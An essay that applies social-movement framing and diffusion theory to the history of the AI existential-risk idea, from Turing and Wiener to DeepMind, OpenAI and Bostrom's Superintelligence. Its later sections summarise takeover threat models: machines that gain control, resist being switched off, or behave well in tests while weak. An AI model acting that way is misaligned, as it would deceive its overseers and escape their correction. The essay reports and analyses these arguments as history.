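# How the existential-risk frame about AI spread among developers, advocates and regulators

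## What a frame is and how frames spread

The existential-risk frame is a way of presenting artificial intelligence (AI) in which human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, is the main problem to solve. The basic argument is that companies and governments may build AI systems that are more capable than people and have goals that conflict with human ones. Nobody may be able to correct such a system or switch it off once it is running. On this view, the mistake would be permanent, so people have to prevent it by learning how to control such systems, slowing or halting work on them, or agreeing rules that bind every country able to build them. The idea began with a few mathematicians and writers. By 2026, AI companies, campaign groups and governments were using versions of it that differed a good deal.

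The central term dates from 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom arrived at this definition by sorting risks by scope, the size of the group in danger, and intensity, how badly each member would fare. An endurable harm is one that people can recover from or at least cope with, while a terminal harm kills them or cripples their lives for good.

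| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | Death |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

The definition covers the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become, even if people survive, so permanent disempowerment by machines counts alongside extinction. But it leaves out many horrors. A Nazi-style empire that ruled for ten years would be endurable in Bostrom's scheme, because humanity could eventually recover. Harms of that size belong under catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths or huge damage, that need not threaten humanity as a whole. Speakers often switch between "existential risk" and "catastrophic risk", which changes what a law or company policy has to prevent. A later wording, in *Existential Risk*, refers to the loss of potential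 for "desirable" future development, which requires a judgement about which futures are worth having.

How a claim spreads is a separate question from whether it is true. People pass on true and false claims by the same routes, and a claim only has to convince some audience to spread. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), a review of research on how movements present their causes, cites the extreme case of the Heaven's Gate group, whose members killed themselves because they believed a spacecraft behind a comet would carry them to heaven. A long list of adopters is also weak evidence that a claim is true. *Made to Fit*, by Ansari, Fiss and Zajac, describes economic models in which firms copy high-status early adopters even when their own information suggests they shouldn't. Likewise, if money or commercial interest helped a warning spread, that explains its reach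 but leaves open whether it is right.

### Diagnosis, remedy and motive

Erving Goffman brought the idea of frames into sociology in *Frame Analysis* (1974). He used the term for the schemes of interpretation with which people recognise and label what is going on around them. Scholars of social movements gave the idea a more political meaning. They define a frame as an interpretation of what the problem is, who or what causes it, what people should do and why they should act. Activists build frames to win support, and they do so in argument with one another, with opponents and with the press.

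Benford and Snow divide this work into three core tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and assigns blame for it. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy, or at least a plan of attack. Motivational framing gives people a reason to take part, which they may lack even if they accept the diagnosis and approve of the remedy.

Robert Benford's research on the American nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s shows how each task can go wrong. The peace groups agreed that nuclear war was the danger but quarrelled bitterly over its cause. They variously blamed moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of states, the United States, the Soviet Union, or both. Such quarrels matter because a diagnosis limits which remedies look reasonable. A group that blames arms manufacturers will want something done about them, and may consider a treaty between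 two governments irrelevant.

Benford also studied the reasons activists gave each other for acting. He found four vocabularies of motive: severity (how bad the threat is), urgency (how soon it will come), efficacy (whether action can succeed) and propriety (whether one has a duty to act). Activists who stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it, so they put more emphasis on the duty to act whatever the odds.

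This finding comes from a single movement and concerns the activists who were spreading the message, so it is not evidence that alarming messages discourage the general public. Even so, the AI case is similar. In the existential-risk frame, the danger is as severe as it can be, and advocates usually add that time is short. If Benford's result carries over, they should find it easy to explain why the problem matters but hard to explain why an ordinary person's effort would help, and they should appeal heavily to duty.

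### Fitting a frame to an audience

A frame that satisfies the people who made it may mean nothing to anyone else. In *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986) coined the term "frame alignment" for linking a movement's aims to what individuals already value and believe. Drawing on fieldwork in two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements, they identified four alignment processes: bridging, amplification, extension and transformation.

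Suppose a campaigner wants a trade union to support limits on advanced AI. She could use bridging, which connects people or groups who share a view but have had no contact, by finding members who already fear that nobody will be able to control the technology and putting them in touch with her organisation. With amplification, she would appeal to a belief the union already holds, such as that workers must have the power to stop a dangerous machine. With extension, she would widen her own programme to include the union's concerns, and campaign on job losses as well as extinction. Transformation is the most demanding for the audience, because she would have to persuade members that they have misunderstood the whole matter, and that what they regard as office software is an early form of something that could displace humanity.

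Benford and Snow report that extending a frame to gain allies often causes disputes inside a movement over ideological purity, efficiency and territory. In the American labour movement of 1866 to 1886, ordinary members extended the frame themselves, in directions their leaders found hard to accept. A movement that widens its message may therefore gain supporters who want something else from it.

A frame's resonance is how strongly it takes hold. Benford and Snow trace resonance to six factors. A frame's credibility depends on its consistency, its empirical credibility and the standing of its speakers. Its salience, or how much it matters to the audience, depends on its centrality and its fit with experience and with cultural narratives.

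| Factor | What it depends on | A case in Benford and Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether a group's claims agree with each other and with its conduct | Operation Rescue, an American anti-abortion group, professed non-violence and used tactics at odds with it |
| Empirical credibility | Whether the audience can point to something in the world as evidence | Chinese students in 1989 cited Gorbachev's reforms as a sign that reform was possible in China |
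| Standing of the speakers | Whether the audience regards them as expert or important | Peace groups recruited former members of the defence establishment, such as Daniel Ellsberg, to speak at rallies |
| Centrality | How much the values at stake matter in the audience's life | Conservative Protestants organised against pornography |
| Fit with experience | Whether the claim matches what people meet every day | Many Czech women, exhausted by compulsory paid work under communism, rejected feminist appeals in the 1990s |
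| Fit with cultural narratives | Whether the claim agrees with familiar stories and assumptions | The students of 1989 drew on Chinese traditions of self-sacrifice and devotion to the community |

The existential-risk frame starts out weak on two of these. No existential disaster has ever happened, and Bostrom remarked that people may find such risks hard to take seriously for that reason. For most of the frame's history, little in everyday experience also resembled losing control of a machine. The frame therefore depends heavily on the standing of its speakers. A handful of recognised scientists can give it a kind of credibility that thousands of worried citizens cannot, but only with audiences that respect scientists.

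Opponents put forward counter-frames, which are interpretations meant to discredit or replace a movement's own, and the movement has to answer them. The Chinese students foresaw that the state would describe them as a source of "turmoil", so they kept their demands reformist to make the charge less plausible. Resonance does not always decide which frame wins. Benford and Snow cite Steve Valocchi's study of the American civil rights movement, in which the equal rights frame prevailed over its rivals inside the movement because of who controlled the funding, whom political elites favoured and whom they repressed. Where a few funders pay for most of a movement's work, Valocchi's explanation is worth considering before one based on the power of the message.

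### Personal ties, brokers and media

Diffusion is the spread of an idea or practice through a population. Givan, Roberts and Soule, in *The Dimensions of Diffusion*, distinguish three ways that protest tactics and frames spread.

People learn from those they know and tend to believe them. A researcher who interviewed 500 African American men about the Detroit riot of 1967 found that personal communication was their main source of information. But personal networks are often closed, so an idea can convince everyone in one circle and go no further unless some members have connections outside it.

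The mass media and the internet reach people who have no such connections. They carry information without the trust that exists between acquaintances, so the audience needs another reason to pay attention, often a sense of likeness. In 1976 activists at Seabrook, New Hampshire, imitated a mass demonstration held at a German nuclear site two years before. Simplification helps here too, because people far away can take up an idea more easily when it has a general form that does not depend on its original setting.

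A broker is a person or organisation that connects two groups that would otherwise have no contact. Non-governmental organisations acted as brokers when they carried the campaign against genetically modified crops from Western Europe to developing countries. Brokers' own beliefs and interests can affect what they pass on, sometimes to the disadvantage of the groups they connect.

Whatever the route, the total number of adopters often follows an S-shaped curve: slow at first, then steep, then flat. Frank Bass, who worked on marketing, published in 1969 a simple model that produces such a curve. In each period,

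new adopters = (p + qF)(1 − F)

where F is the share of the population that has already adopted, p is the strength of outside influence, such as news coverage, and q is the strength of imitation. The term (1 − F) is the share still left to persuade. Take 1,000 organisations, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, values chosen purely for illustration. At the start F is zero, so imitation does nothing and outside influence brings in 3%, or 30 organisations. In period 2, F is 0.03, and the equation gives (0.03 + 0.4 × 0.03) × 0.97, or about 0.041, which is 41 more. In period 3 it gives (0.03 + 0.4 × 0.071) × 0.929, about 0.054, or 54 more.

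| Period | New through outside influence | New through imitation | All new adopters | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 29 | 12 | 41 | 71 |
| 3 | 28 | 26 | 54 | 125 |
| 4 | 26 | 44 | 70 | 195 |
| 6 | 22 | 81 | 103 | 384 |
| 8 | 15 | 100 | 115 | 612 |
| 10 | 8 | 81 | 89 | 808 |

Growth is fastest around period 8, when roughly half have adopted, then slows because fewer people are left. Without imitation (q = 0), about 263 people would have adopted after ten periods instead of 808. Nobody would adopt without outside influence (p = 0). A burst of publicity can therefore look unimportant at the time, because it brings in few adopters directly, but still lead to most of the later ones through imitation.

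Bass treated everyone as equally open to persuasion. Mark Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), started from the differences between people. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before he or she will join in. Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people, one with a threshold of 0, one with 1, one with 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot by breaking a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

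If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would follow, and the riot would end with a single rioter. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51. If the person with a threshold of 50 had a threshold of 51 instead, the riot would stop at 50 people. In the crowd that stopped at one rioter, a single outsider who needed no encouragement would be enough to restart the riot. With two people acting, both people with a threshold of 2 would join, and the rest of the crowd would follow.

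The same reasoning applies to companies and governments that hesitate to be the first to endorse a warning. Two groups with nearly identical opinions can end up at opposite extremes, so a warning's failure to spread is weak evidence of how many people privately agreed with it. A sudden wave of endorsements is also weak evidence that many people changed their minds, since a single signature or letter may have prompted them to state opinions they already held.

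### What adopters change

In the Bass and Granovetter models, everyone adopts the same thing, which seldom happens in politics. In local translation, people reword and reshape an imported idea to fit local beliefs, institutions and interests. The best-known account of this in international relations is Amitav Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* (2004). Acharya studied the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, whose members held firmly to a rule against interfering in each other's affairs. In the 1990s they accepted a foreign proposal for regional security talks because they could graft it onto their habit of informal consultation, but they resisted proposals that would have let members intervene in one another's domestic troubles.

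Acharya called the process norm localization. Local leaders drop the parts of a foreign idea that offend existing beliefs and attach the rest to practices that people already regard as legitimate. Localization is more likely when the idea promises to strengthen the standing of local institutions, and when its local champions are people the community trusts, not agents of a foreign power or movement. A community can also reject the idea outright or replace its old norm entirely, but Acharya thought replacement was rare.

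In Acharya's terms, governments would probably prune the existential-risk frame's position on national sovereignty. Bostrom wrote that respect for national sovereignty is no legitimate excuse for failing to take measures against a major existential risk. A government that guards its sovereignty could reject that claim and still accept almost everything else about the danger.

Benford and Snow call it strategic selection when the importer picks out and adapts a foreign idea, and strategic fitting when the exporter tailors the idea to the host culture. American gay and lesbian groups, for instance, selected the women's movement's claim that all women are at risk at all times and applied it to violence against their own members. The distinction matters in studying how the AI-risk frame spread, because a government that has adapted an idea for its own purposes has more reason to keep it than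 one that accepted an outsider's wording.

To compare translations one needs some measure of how much has changed. Ansari and colleagues offer two, which they developed for management practices in companies. Fidelity is how closely the adopted version resembles the one before it. Extensiveness is how far the adopter carries it out. Neither implies the other, and together they give four patterns. Applied to a government that takes up the existential-risk frame, they might look like this:

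- Full and true adaptation, with high fidelity and high extensiveness: the government names extinction as the problem and sets up a large, well-funded agency to prevent it.
- Low-dosage adaptation, with high fidelity and low extensiveness: it uses the same words and assigns two officials.
- Tailored adaptation, with low fidelity and high extensiveness: it spends heavily on "AI safety" and means by it fraud, discrimination and unreliable products.
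- Distant adaptation, with low fidelity and low extensiveness: a minister mentions "AI safety" in a speech about consumer protection, and nothing further happens.

Fidelity here is measured against the previous version, not the original, so gradual drift is easy to miss. If four successive adopters each kept 80% of what they received, each could fairly claim to have been faithful, but the last would hold about 41% of the original.

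Adopters change what they adopt because it fits them poorly, and Ansari and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fit. Technical fit depends on the skills and systems the adopter already has; a ministry without engineers can do little with a rule about testing AI models. Cultural fit depends on values and beliefs. Political fit depends on interests and on who holds power. The time of adoption may also matter, although researchers disagree about how. In economic accounts, early adopters get the poorer fit because little is known yet, and later adopters learn from them. In sociological accounts, late adopters get the poorer fit because by then they adopt to look respectable, whether or not the thing suits them.

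### Experts, norms and the stages of adoption

Most of the theory so far comes from the study of movements that seek large numbers of followers, or of firms that copy each other. Expert advice can reach governments more directly. Peter Haas's 1992 essay *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* describes networks of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy-makers need. The members of an epistemic community share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy aim. They have most influence when officials are too uncertain to know where the national interest lies and have to ask for advice. The influence lasts longer if members take posts inside government. Haas had earlier found this pattern in the Mediterranean, where ecologists and marine scientists helped draw their governments into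 an agreement on pollution. Physicists concerned with nuclear weapons are a precedent closer to AI.

A group must have all four shared features to fit the concept. Experts who agreed that AI was dangerous but had no common standard for judging the evidence would be closer to an interest group whose members are well qualified. Haas's account also shows how a cause might succeed without a mass constituency, meaning a large body of people who would vote, march, pay dues or strike for it. But officials who listened because they were uncertain may stop once they have made up their minds, and the experts can't threaten them with the loss of votes.

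*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how new standards of conduct spread in a three-stage "norm life cycle". First, committed individuals, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade a critical mass of states to adopt a new standard. After this tipping point, other governments join in a cascade, largely for reputation and esteem. In the last stage, internalization, officials and professionals take the standard for granted and no longer argue about it. Finnemore and Sikkink thought that tipping seldom came before about a third of states had adopted the standard, and that some states counted for more than others. Their example is the ban on anti-personnel land mines. About 60 governments supported it by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

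A cascade like this resembles Granovetter's crowd, with states in place of rioters, and is just as fragile before the tipping point. Land mines are only partly comparable to advanced AI, because most of the governments that renounced mines gave up little. A few countries and companies build the most capable AI systems, and a hundred signatures from other countries would not restrain them.

These accounts suggest a four-stage scale for measuring how far a company, government or international body has adopted the existential-risk frame. The first stage is awareness, when people inside the organization know the claim and discuss it. Ties, brokers and media can spread the frame this far on their own, but no further. The second is endorsement, when the organization's leaders publicly accept the claim as serious, in a speech or with a signature. Thresholds and cascades depend on endorsements because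 others can count them. The third is institution, when the organization sets up something that costs money and outlasts the speech, such as a standing office, a budget, staff or a regular procedure. At this stage, the experts of an epistemic community find posts. The fourth is legal obligation, a binding duty that somebody can enforce.

Adopters can skip stages of the scale or move back down it. A legislature may impose a duty on companies whose leaders never endorsed the claim, and a new government can close an office that its predecessor opened. The stage also needs to be considered alongside fidelity, because a statute on catastrophic risk may be at the top of the scale and contain nothing about extinction. A legal obligation is also different from what Finnemore and Sikkink meant by internalization. For example, the campaign against genetically modified crops heavily influenced an international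 system of regulation, but Givan and colleagues note that farmers with money at stake in the new seeds routinely get around it.

### Explaining success without hindsight

The most damaging criticism of framing theory came from one of its founders. *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective* (Benford, 1997) argues that researchers start with a successful movement, look back at the frames its activists used, and credit those frames with the success. Such explanations are circular because they attribute a frame's success to its resonance, then cite the success as evidence that it resonated. Hardly anyone studies frames that failed. Three years later, Benford and Snow found that studies of framing contests still explained little about their outcomes, beyond the tautology that the winners had the most resonant frames. The same objection applies to Snow and colleagues' claim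 that alignment is necessary for taking part, unless researchers measure alignment before people join.

Some evidence points the other way. Daniel Cress and David Snow compared what 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities had obtained. They found six combinations of circumstances that led to one or more kinds of success. A well-developed diagnosis, remedy or both appeared in more of these combinations than any other condition, and no other condition appeared in more than three. Benford and Snow call this finding only suggestive, which seems right for a comparison of 15 cases.

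Another objection is that the theory confuses frames with ideologies. Oliver and Johnston, in *What a Good Idea! Ideologies and Frames in Social Movement Research*, argue that an ideology is a system of ideas about how society works and what is right, which people acquire through reasoning and upbringing, while a frame is a way of presenting an issue. In their example, both sides of the US abortion debate came to use a civil rights frame, one for the rights of the foetus and the other for the rights of the woman, although their ideologies were directly opposed. A researcher who treated the frame as the ideology would conclude that the two sides agreed. Oliver and Johnston also think that talk of frames and resonance makes political ideas look like products that leaders market to followers.

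In *Clarifying the Relationship between Framing and Ideology*, Snow and Benford reply that they never proposed dropping the concept of ideology, but concede that they glossed over its relation to framing. In their view, activists build frames from parts of ideologies, which also limit what frames they can build. They add that observers can watch people framing issues in meetings and in arguments with opponents. The distinction between framing and ideology is useful for AI, where a company executive and a campaigner may both speak of extinction but hold quite different beliefs about markets, states and technology. The reply does not answer the charge of circular explanation. To avoid circularity, researchers have to assess how well a frame suits an audience before they know the outcome, and also study places where the same frame failed.

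Two bodies may also adopt the same idea at about the same time without influencing each other. In the 1980s the urban poor of many indebted countries rioted against austerity measures that the International Monetary Fund had pressed their governments to adopt. Givan and colleagues point out that such protests, however alike, may be independent responses to similar hardship. Establishing diffusion requires evidence of a link, either a network that joined the places or news from one that informed and inspired people in another.

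This confusion is especially likely with AI, because a new product can become available in many countries on the same day. If two governments announce measures within a month of its release, both may simply be reacting to the product. Records of who met whom, who advised the minister, and who paid for the conference are better evidence than timing. Shared oddities of wording can be better still. Ansari and colleagues mention 1969 research by Jack Walker documenting policies that adopters had copied word for word, including typographical errors. Governments reacting separately to the same event might well adopt similar policies, but they would be very unlikely to make the same typographical error. For AI, the equivalent would be an unusual phrase, an odd choice of example, or a numerical limit with no obvious local reason.

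Another test is to look at who was exposed. Givan and colleagues describe Daniel Myers's finding that American riots with national news coverage increased later rioting across the country, while smaller riots with only local coverage increased it only nearby. Shared grievances alone would not explain why the effect followed the reach of the news. A comparable study of AI would check whether, among organisations that had all seen the same product or accident, those in touch with advocates of the existential-risk frame described it differently from the rest. Events and contacts may both have played a part, since an accident can determine when a government speaks about AI and its advisers can determine whether it speaks of extinction, fraud or lost jobs.

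## From early warnings to the founding of AI laboratories, 1951 to 2016

Eminent scientists warned that machines might take control of humanity half a century before anyone organised around the idea. In a 1951 talk, the British mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out the basic principles of the computer, predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and said people should expect them "to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of such arguments, quotes the passage. Its author, Luke Muehlhauser, then ran the Singularity Institute, founded in 2000. Turing proposed no way of preventing the outcome, and the talk was not published in his lifetime.

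Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, explained how people might lose control of machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described programs at IBM that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. A machine that works much faster than people may finish its task before they understand what it is doing and realize they should switch it off. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output that bankrupts its owner by making unsaleable bottles. A machine trained on war games might likewise sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. People therefore had to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

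I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing, added the idea of runaway improvement in a paper written in 1965. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

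### Why nobody followed

These warnings described a danger but proposed hardly any remedy that readers could take part in. Wiener asked scientists to imagine where their work might lead, and in a U.S. News & World Report interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he described the danger as essentially "intellectual laziness". In a passage that Radical Notes reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that scientists could not even choose to suppress the new techniques, and that trade unions were not receptive to people with a broad education.

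Good's paper, by contrast, gave readers a reason to hurry. Its opening sentence claims that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Later writers usually leave that sentence out, as Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. But in 1970 Good called for an association to consider the dangers, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. According to *History of AI Risk Thought*, a short wiki article, they had not.

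The public of the 1960s also had more immediate reasons to fear machines. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) describes a decade of alarm about automation, in which critics expected machines to take people's jobs or turn the remaining workers into parts of the machinery. Others feared nuclear weapons or, like the writer Lewis Mumford, a "megamachine" that combined technology and bureaucracy. Wiener's warning could support any of these causes without starting a separate one. Everyday experience didn't make the warning more convincing either, since the computers of the time needed instructions for every step, as Burck (1964) explained to the readers of *Fortune* in *Will the computer outwit man?*

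Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program that was Wiener's best example, disputed Wiener's conclusion in *Science* within months. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage collected in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's. Wiener's worry required only a badly stated purpose and a fast machine, not a will. But because Samuel had written the program, his disagreement must have mattered a good deal to readers who could not judge the question themselves.

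Good later changed his mind, but almost nobody heard about it. In 1998, in a biographical note for an award, he wrote that "survival" in his famous sentence should probably read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony. Barrat found it among papers that Good's assistant had kept. Although Good was an eminent scientist, his change of mind had no effect on the debate because no organisation existed to publicise it.

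### How the Singularity Institute and LessWrong assembled the frame

Most of the people who did build such organisations were enthusiasts for the technology. Many of them met on the extropians mailing list, which began in 1991 and drew transhumanists, people who hoped to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) connects transhumanism with a group of writers, among them Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicted in the 1980s and 1990s that AI would overtake human intelligence early in the twenty-first century. Moravec, a roboticist, accepted in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" but still wanted to build them, because he thought only a more capable civilisation could survive plagues, asteroids and the death of the sun.

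Good's argument reached this circle partly through the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who quoted it in his 1993 essay on the coming "singularity", the point at which superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable. Wiener's influence is harder to find. A contributor to the forum LessWrong, in the post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, was surprised by how much the 1960 article overlapped with the forum's own discussions. The post reads like the discovery of a forgotten predecessor, though a single post is weak evidence.

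Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California in 2000. Its original main goal was to develop a "friendly AI", according to Pueyo (2018) in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*. *Timeline of AI safety* says its mission then changed from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. By the time Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues set out its aims in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute was working to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

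Yudkowsky gave the fullest early diagnosis in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a 2008 volume that Bostrom co-edited. He argued that people mislead themselves by imagining a machine mind as a human one. A powerful system with the wrong goals could destroy people without hating them, because it could have another use for the matter they are made of. If such a system improved itself quickly, its makers might not get a second attempt. In his account, the danger came from a technical mistake that well-meaning people could make.

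The problem could be diagnosed differently. Pueyo complains that this literature treated it as technical when it was also political. In his thought experiment, programmers have already succeeded in making AI do what its owners want, and people still suffer. Firms can reinvest what remains of their output after wages, payments to investors, depreciation and taxes. Pueyo argues that if competition favours the firms that reinvest the most, it will push down wages, dividends and taxes until firms grow without benefiting people. He blames market competition and proposes an economy that no longer depends on growth. His mechanism is speculative, but someone who accepted it would have had reason to object to the technology industry, whereas Yudkowsky's account described a research problem that the industry could work on.

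Yudkowsky's diagnosis implied that someone had to work out how to give a machine safe goals before anyone built one powerful enough to be dangerous. This was work for a few gifted mathematicians and the donors who paid them. Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005, made much of the case for acting. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) compared two ways of helping future generations: speeding up technology so that humanity settles the galaxies sooner, and raising the chance that humanity survives to settle them at all. If the settled future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, which is 1% of a billion. On a utilitarian view, therefore, even a tiny reduction in existential risk was worth more than almost any gain in speed.

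Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as a rationalist forum, one of many hubs in a wider network discussing the rapid growth of AI. Its essays taught readers to notice errors in their own thinking and to follow arguments about probability even to conclusions that sounded absurd. Members knew that outsiders often dismissed AI risk as science fiction. For that reason, one commenter on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, an earlier history in Muehlhauser's series, suggested introducing Vinge as a "professor of computer science" as well as a novelist.

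In Benford's study of the nuclear disarmament movement, activists who dwelt on the severity of the threat lost confidence in their ability to affect it. The AI writers avoided this by presenting the problem as one that a few people could solve. A talented programmer or a rich donor could believe that their effort might decide humanity's future. Everyone else had little to do except read, which suited a research institute but would not have built a mass movement.

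### From the Singularity Summit to DeepMind and OpenAI

The Institute connected with the technology industry mainly through the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, started in 2006. The conference brought together people who feared superhuman AI and people who wanted to build it, and many attendees belonged to both groups. Thiel was also a major donor to the Institute.

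Shane Legg, who had written a doctoral thesis entitled *Machine Super Intelligence*, met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former computer game designer, at University College London. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman to build general AI, meaning a system able to learn almost any intellectual task. Most researchers then considered that goal disreputable. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Summit that year, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, whose investment firm became their first major backer. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, also invested. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, describes Tallinn as a major donor to the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so he funded both DeepMind and an organization that warned about the kind of AI it was trying to build.

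In a 2011 interview published on LessWrong, Legg named AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders obtained a promise of an ethics board.

Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, had also invested in DeepMind, and said he did so to keep an eye on AI. Google's purchase of the company worried him. Sam Altman, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he wrote in an email to Musk, which later became public in their legal dispute, that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought it would be better if somebody other than Google developed it first. That December Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI,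 a non-profit laboratory, with Thiel among its funders.

These founders agreed with Yudkowsky that an uncontrolled superhuman machine could end human history. He wanted the safety problem solved before anyone built the machine, but they proposed that careful people should build it before careless ones did. This proposal assumed that somebody would certainly build it and that the builder's character would affect the result. Neither belief was new. Moravec had argued in 1988 that civilisation had little choice about building such machines, and the Singularity Institute had begun by planning to build a friendly one.

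The weak point in the founders' reasoning was the belief that somebody else would build advanced AI anyway, since each company founded on that belief gave the next one better grounds for it. Musk and Altman could point to Google, which owned DeepMind partly because a conference about the risks had helped its founders find money. Altman acknowledged the connection in 2023, when he posted that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent and may have exaggerated, but the meetings and investments that support his claim did happen, and they are evidence that concern about AI risk spread between these groups rather than arising separately in each.

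It is unclear how much fear of extinction motivated the founders, because ambition, curiosity and money would also have given them reasons to start AI laboratories. Altman's email is better evidence than a press release because he wrote it in private, but he may have tailored it to its recipient, a rich man whose fears he knew.

### "Robust and beneficial"

Few established AI researchers had engaged with the argument before 2014, when Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which made the argument hard for them to ignore. Bostrom argued that a machine that reached human ability might improve quickly enough to gain a decisive lead over every rival, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and to prevent people from switching it off. Because the machine might behave well while it was weak, good conduct in tests would prove little. He concluded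 that the likely result was an existential catastrophe unless people solved the problem of control beforehand.

Famous readers spread concern about AI. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) recounts that Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" and that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said he was among those concerned about superintelligence. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike, who later led safety research at OpenAI, credited Yudkowsky and above all Bostrom with bringing long-term safety concerns into the mainstream media. He added that critical voices remained within the AI community.

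Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, did the most to win over that community. He restated the danger as a fault in the way researchers defined success. They built machines to achieve whatever objective a person specified, but people are bad at specifying objectives completely, and an omission does more harm when the machine is more capable. Wiener had written much the same in 1960, and Russell often quoted him. Russell proposed that researchers aim instead for machines that were "provably beneficial" to people. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes this shift as an adjustment to the aims of classical AI. Researchers could accept Russell's view without believing in an intelligence explosion or feeling accused of endangering humanity.

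In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded with the physicist Max Tegmark and others, held a private meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, company leaders and writers on AI risk. An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial: our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and to reap its benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls". The letter did not use the words "extinction" or "existential risk". An accompanying list of research priorities mentioned a possible loss of control to superintelligent systems, but only near the end, after unemployment, autonomous weapons and software testing. The letter was worded broadly enough to fit the views of both Hassabis and Legg, who signed it, and another signatory, Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, who thought fears of a machine takeover misplaced.

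Days later Musk gave the Institute $10 million for research grants. Academics could now apply for money to work on the subject under a respectable title. Pueyo criticized this attempt to manage the issue within limited circles as technocratic.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The gentler wording did not satisfy everyone. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, told an audience in California that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies that the problem is very distant, that nobody can do useful work on it until the circumstances are better known, and that those who worry about it have lost their sense of proportion.

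Russell replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that Ng had chosen the wrong comparison. AI companies were already spending heavily to reach human-level intelligence, so they were more like people planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what everyone would breathe there. This is a good answer to the claim that the problem is too distant, because people would need to plan for air before the launch. It is a weaker answer to the claim that useful work was not yet possible. To answer that, safety researchers had to define problems that an ordinary laboratory could study.

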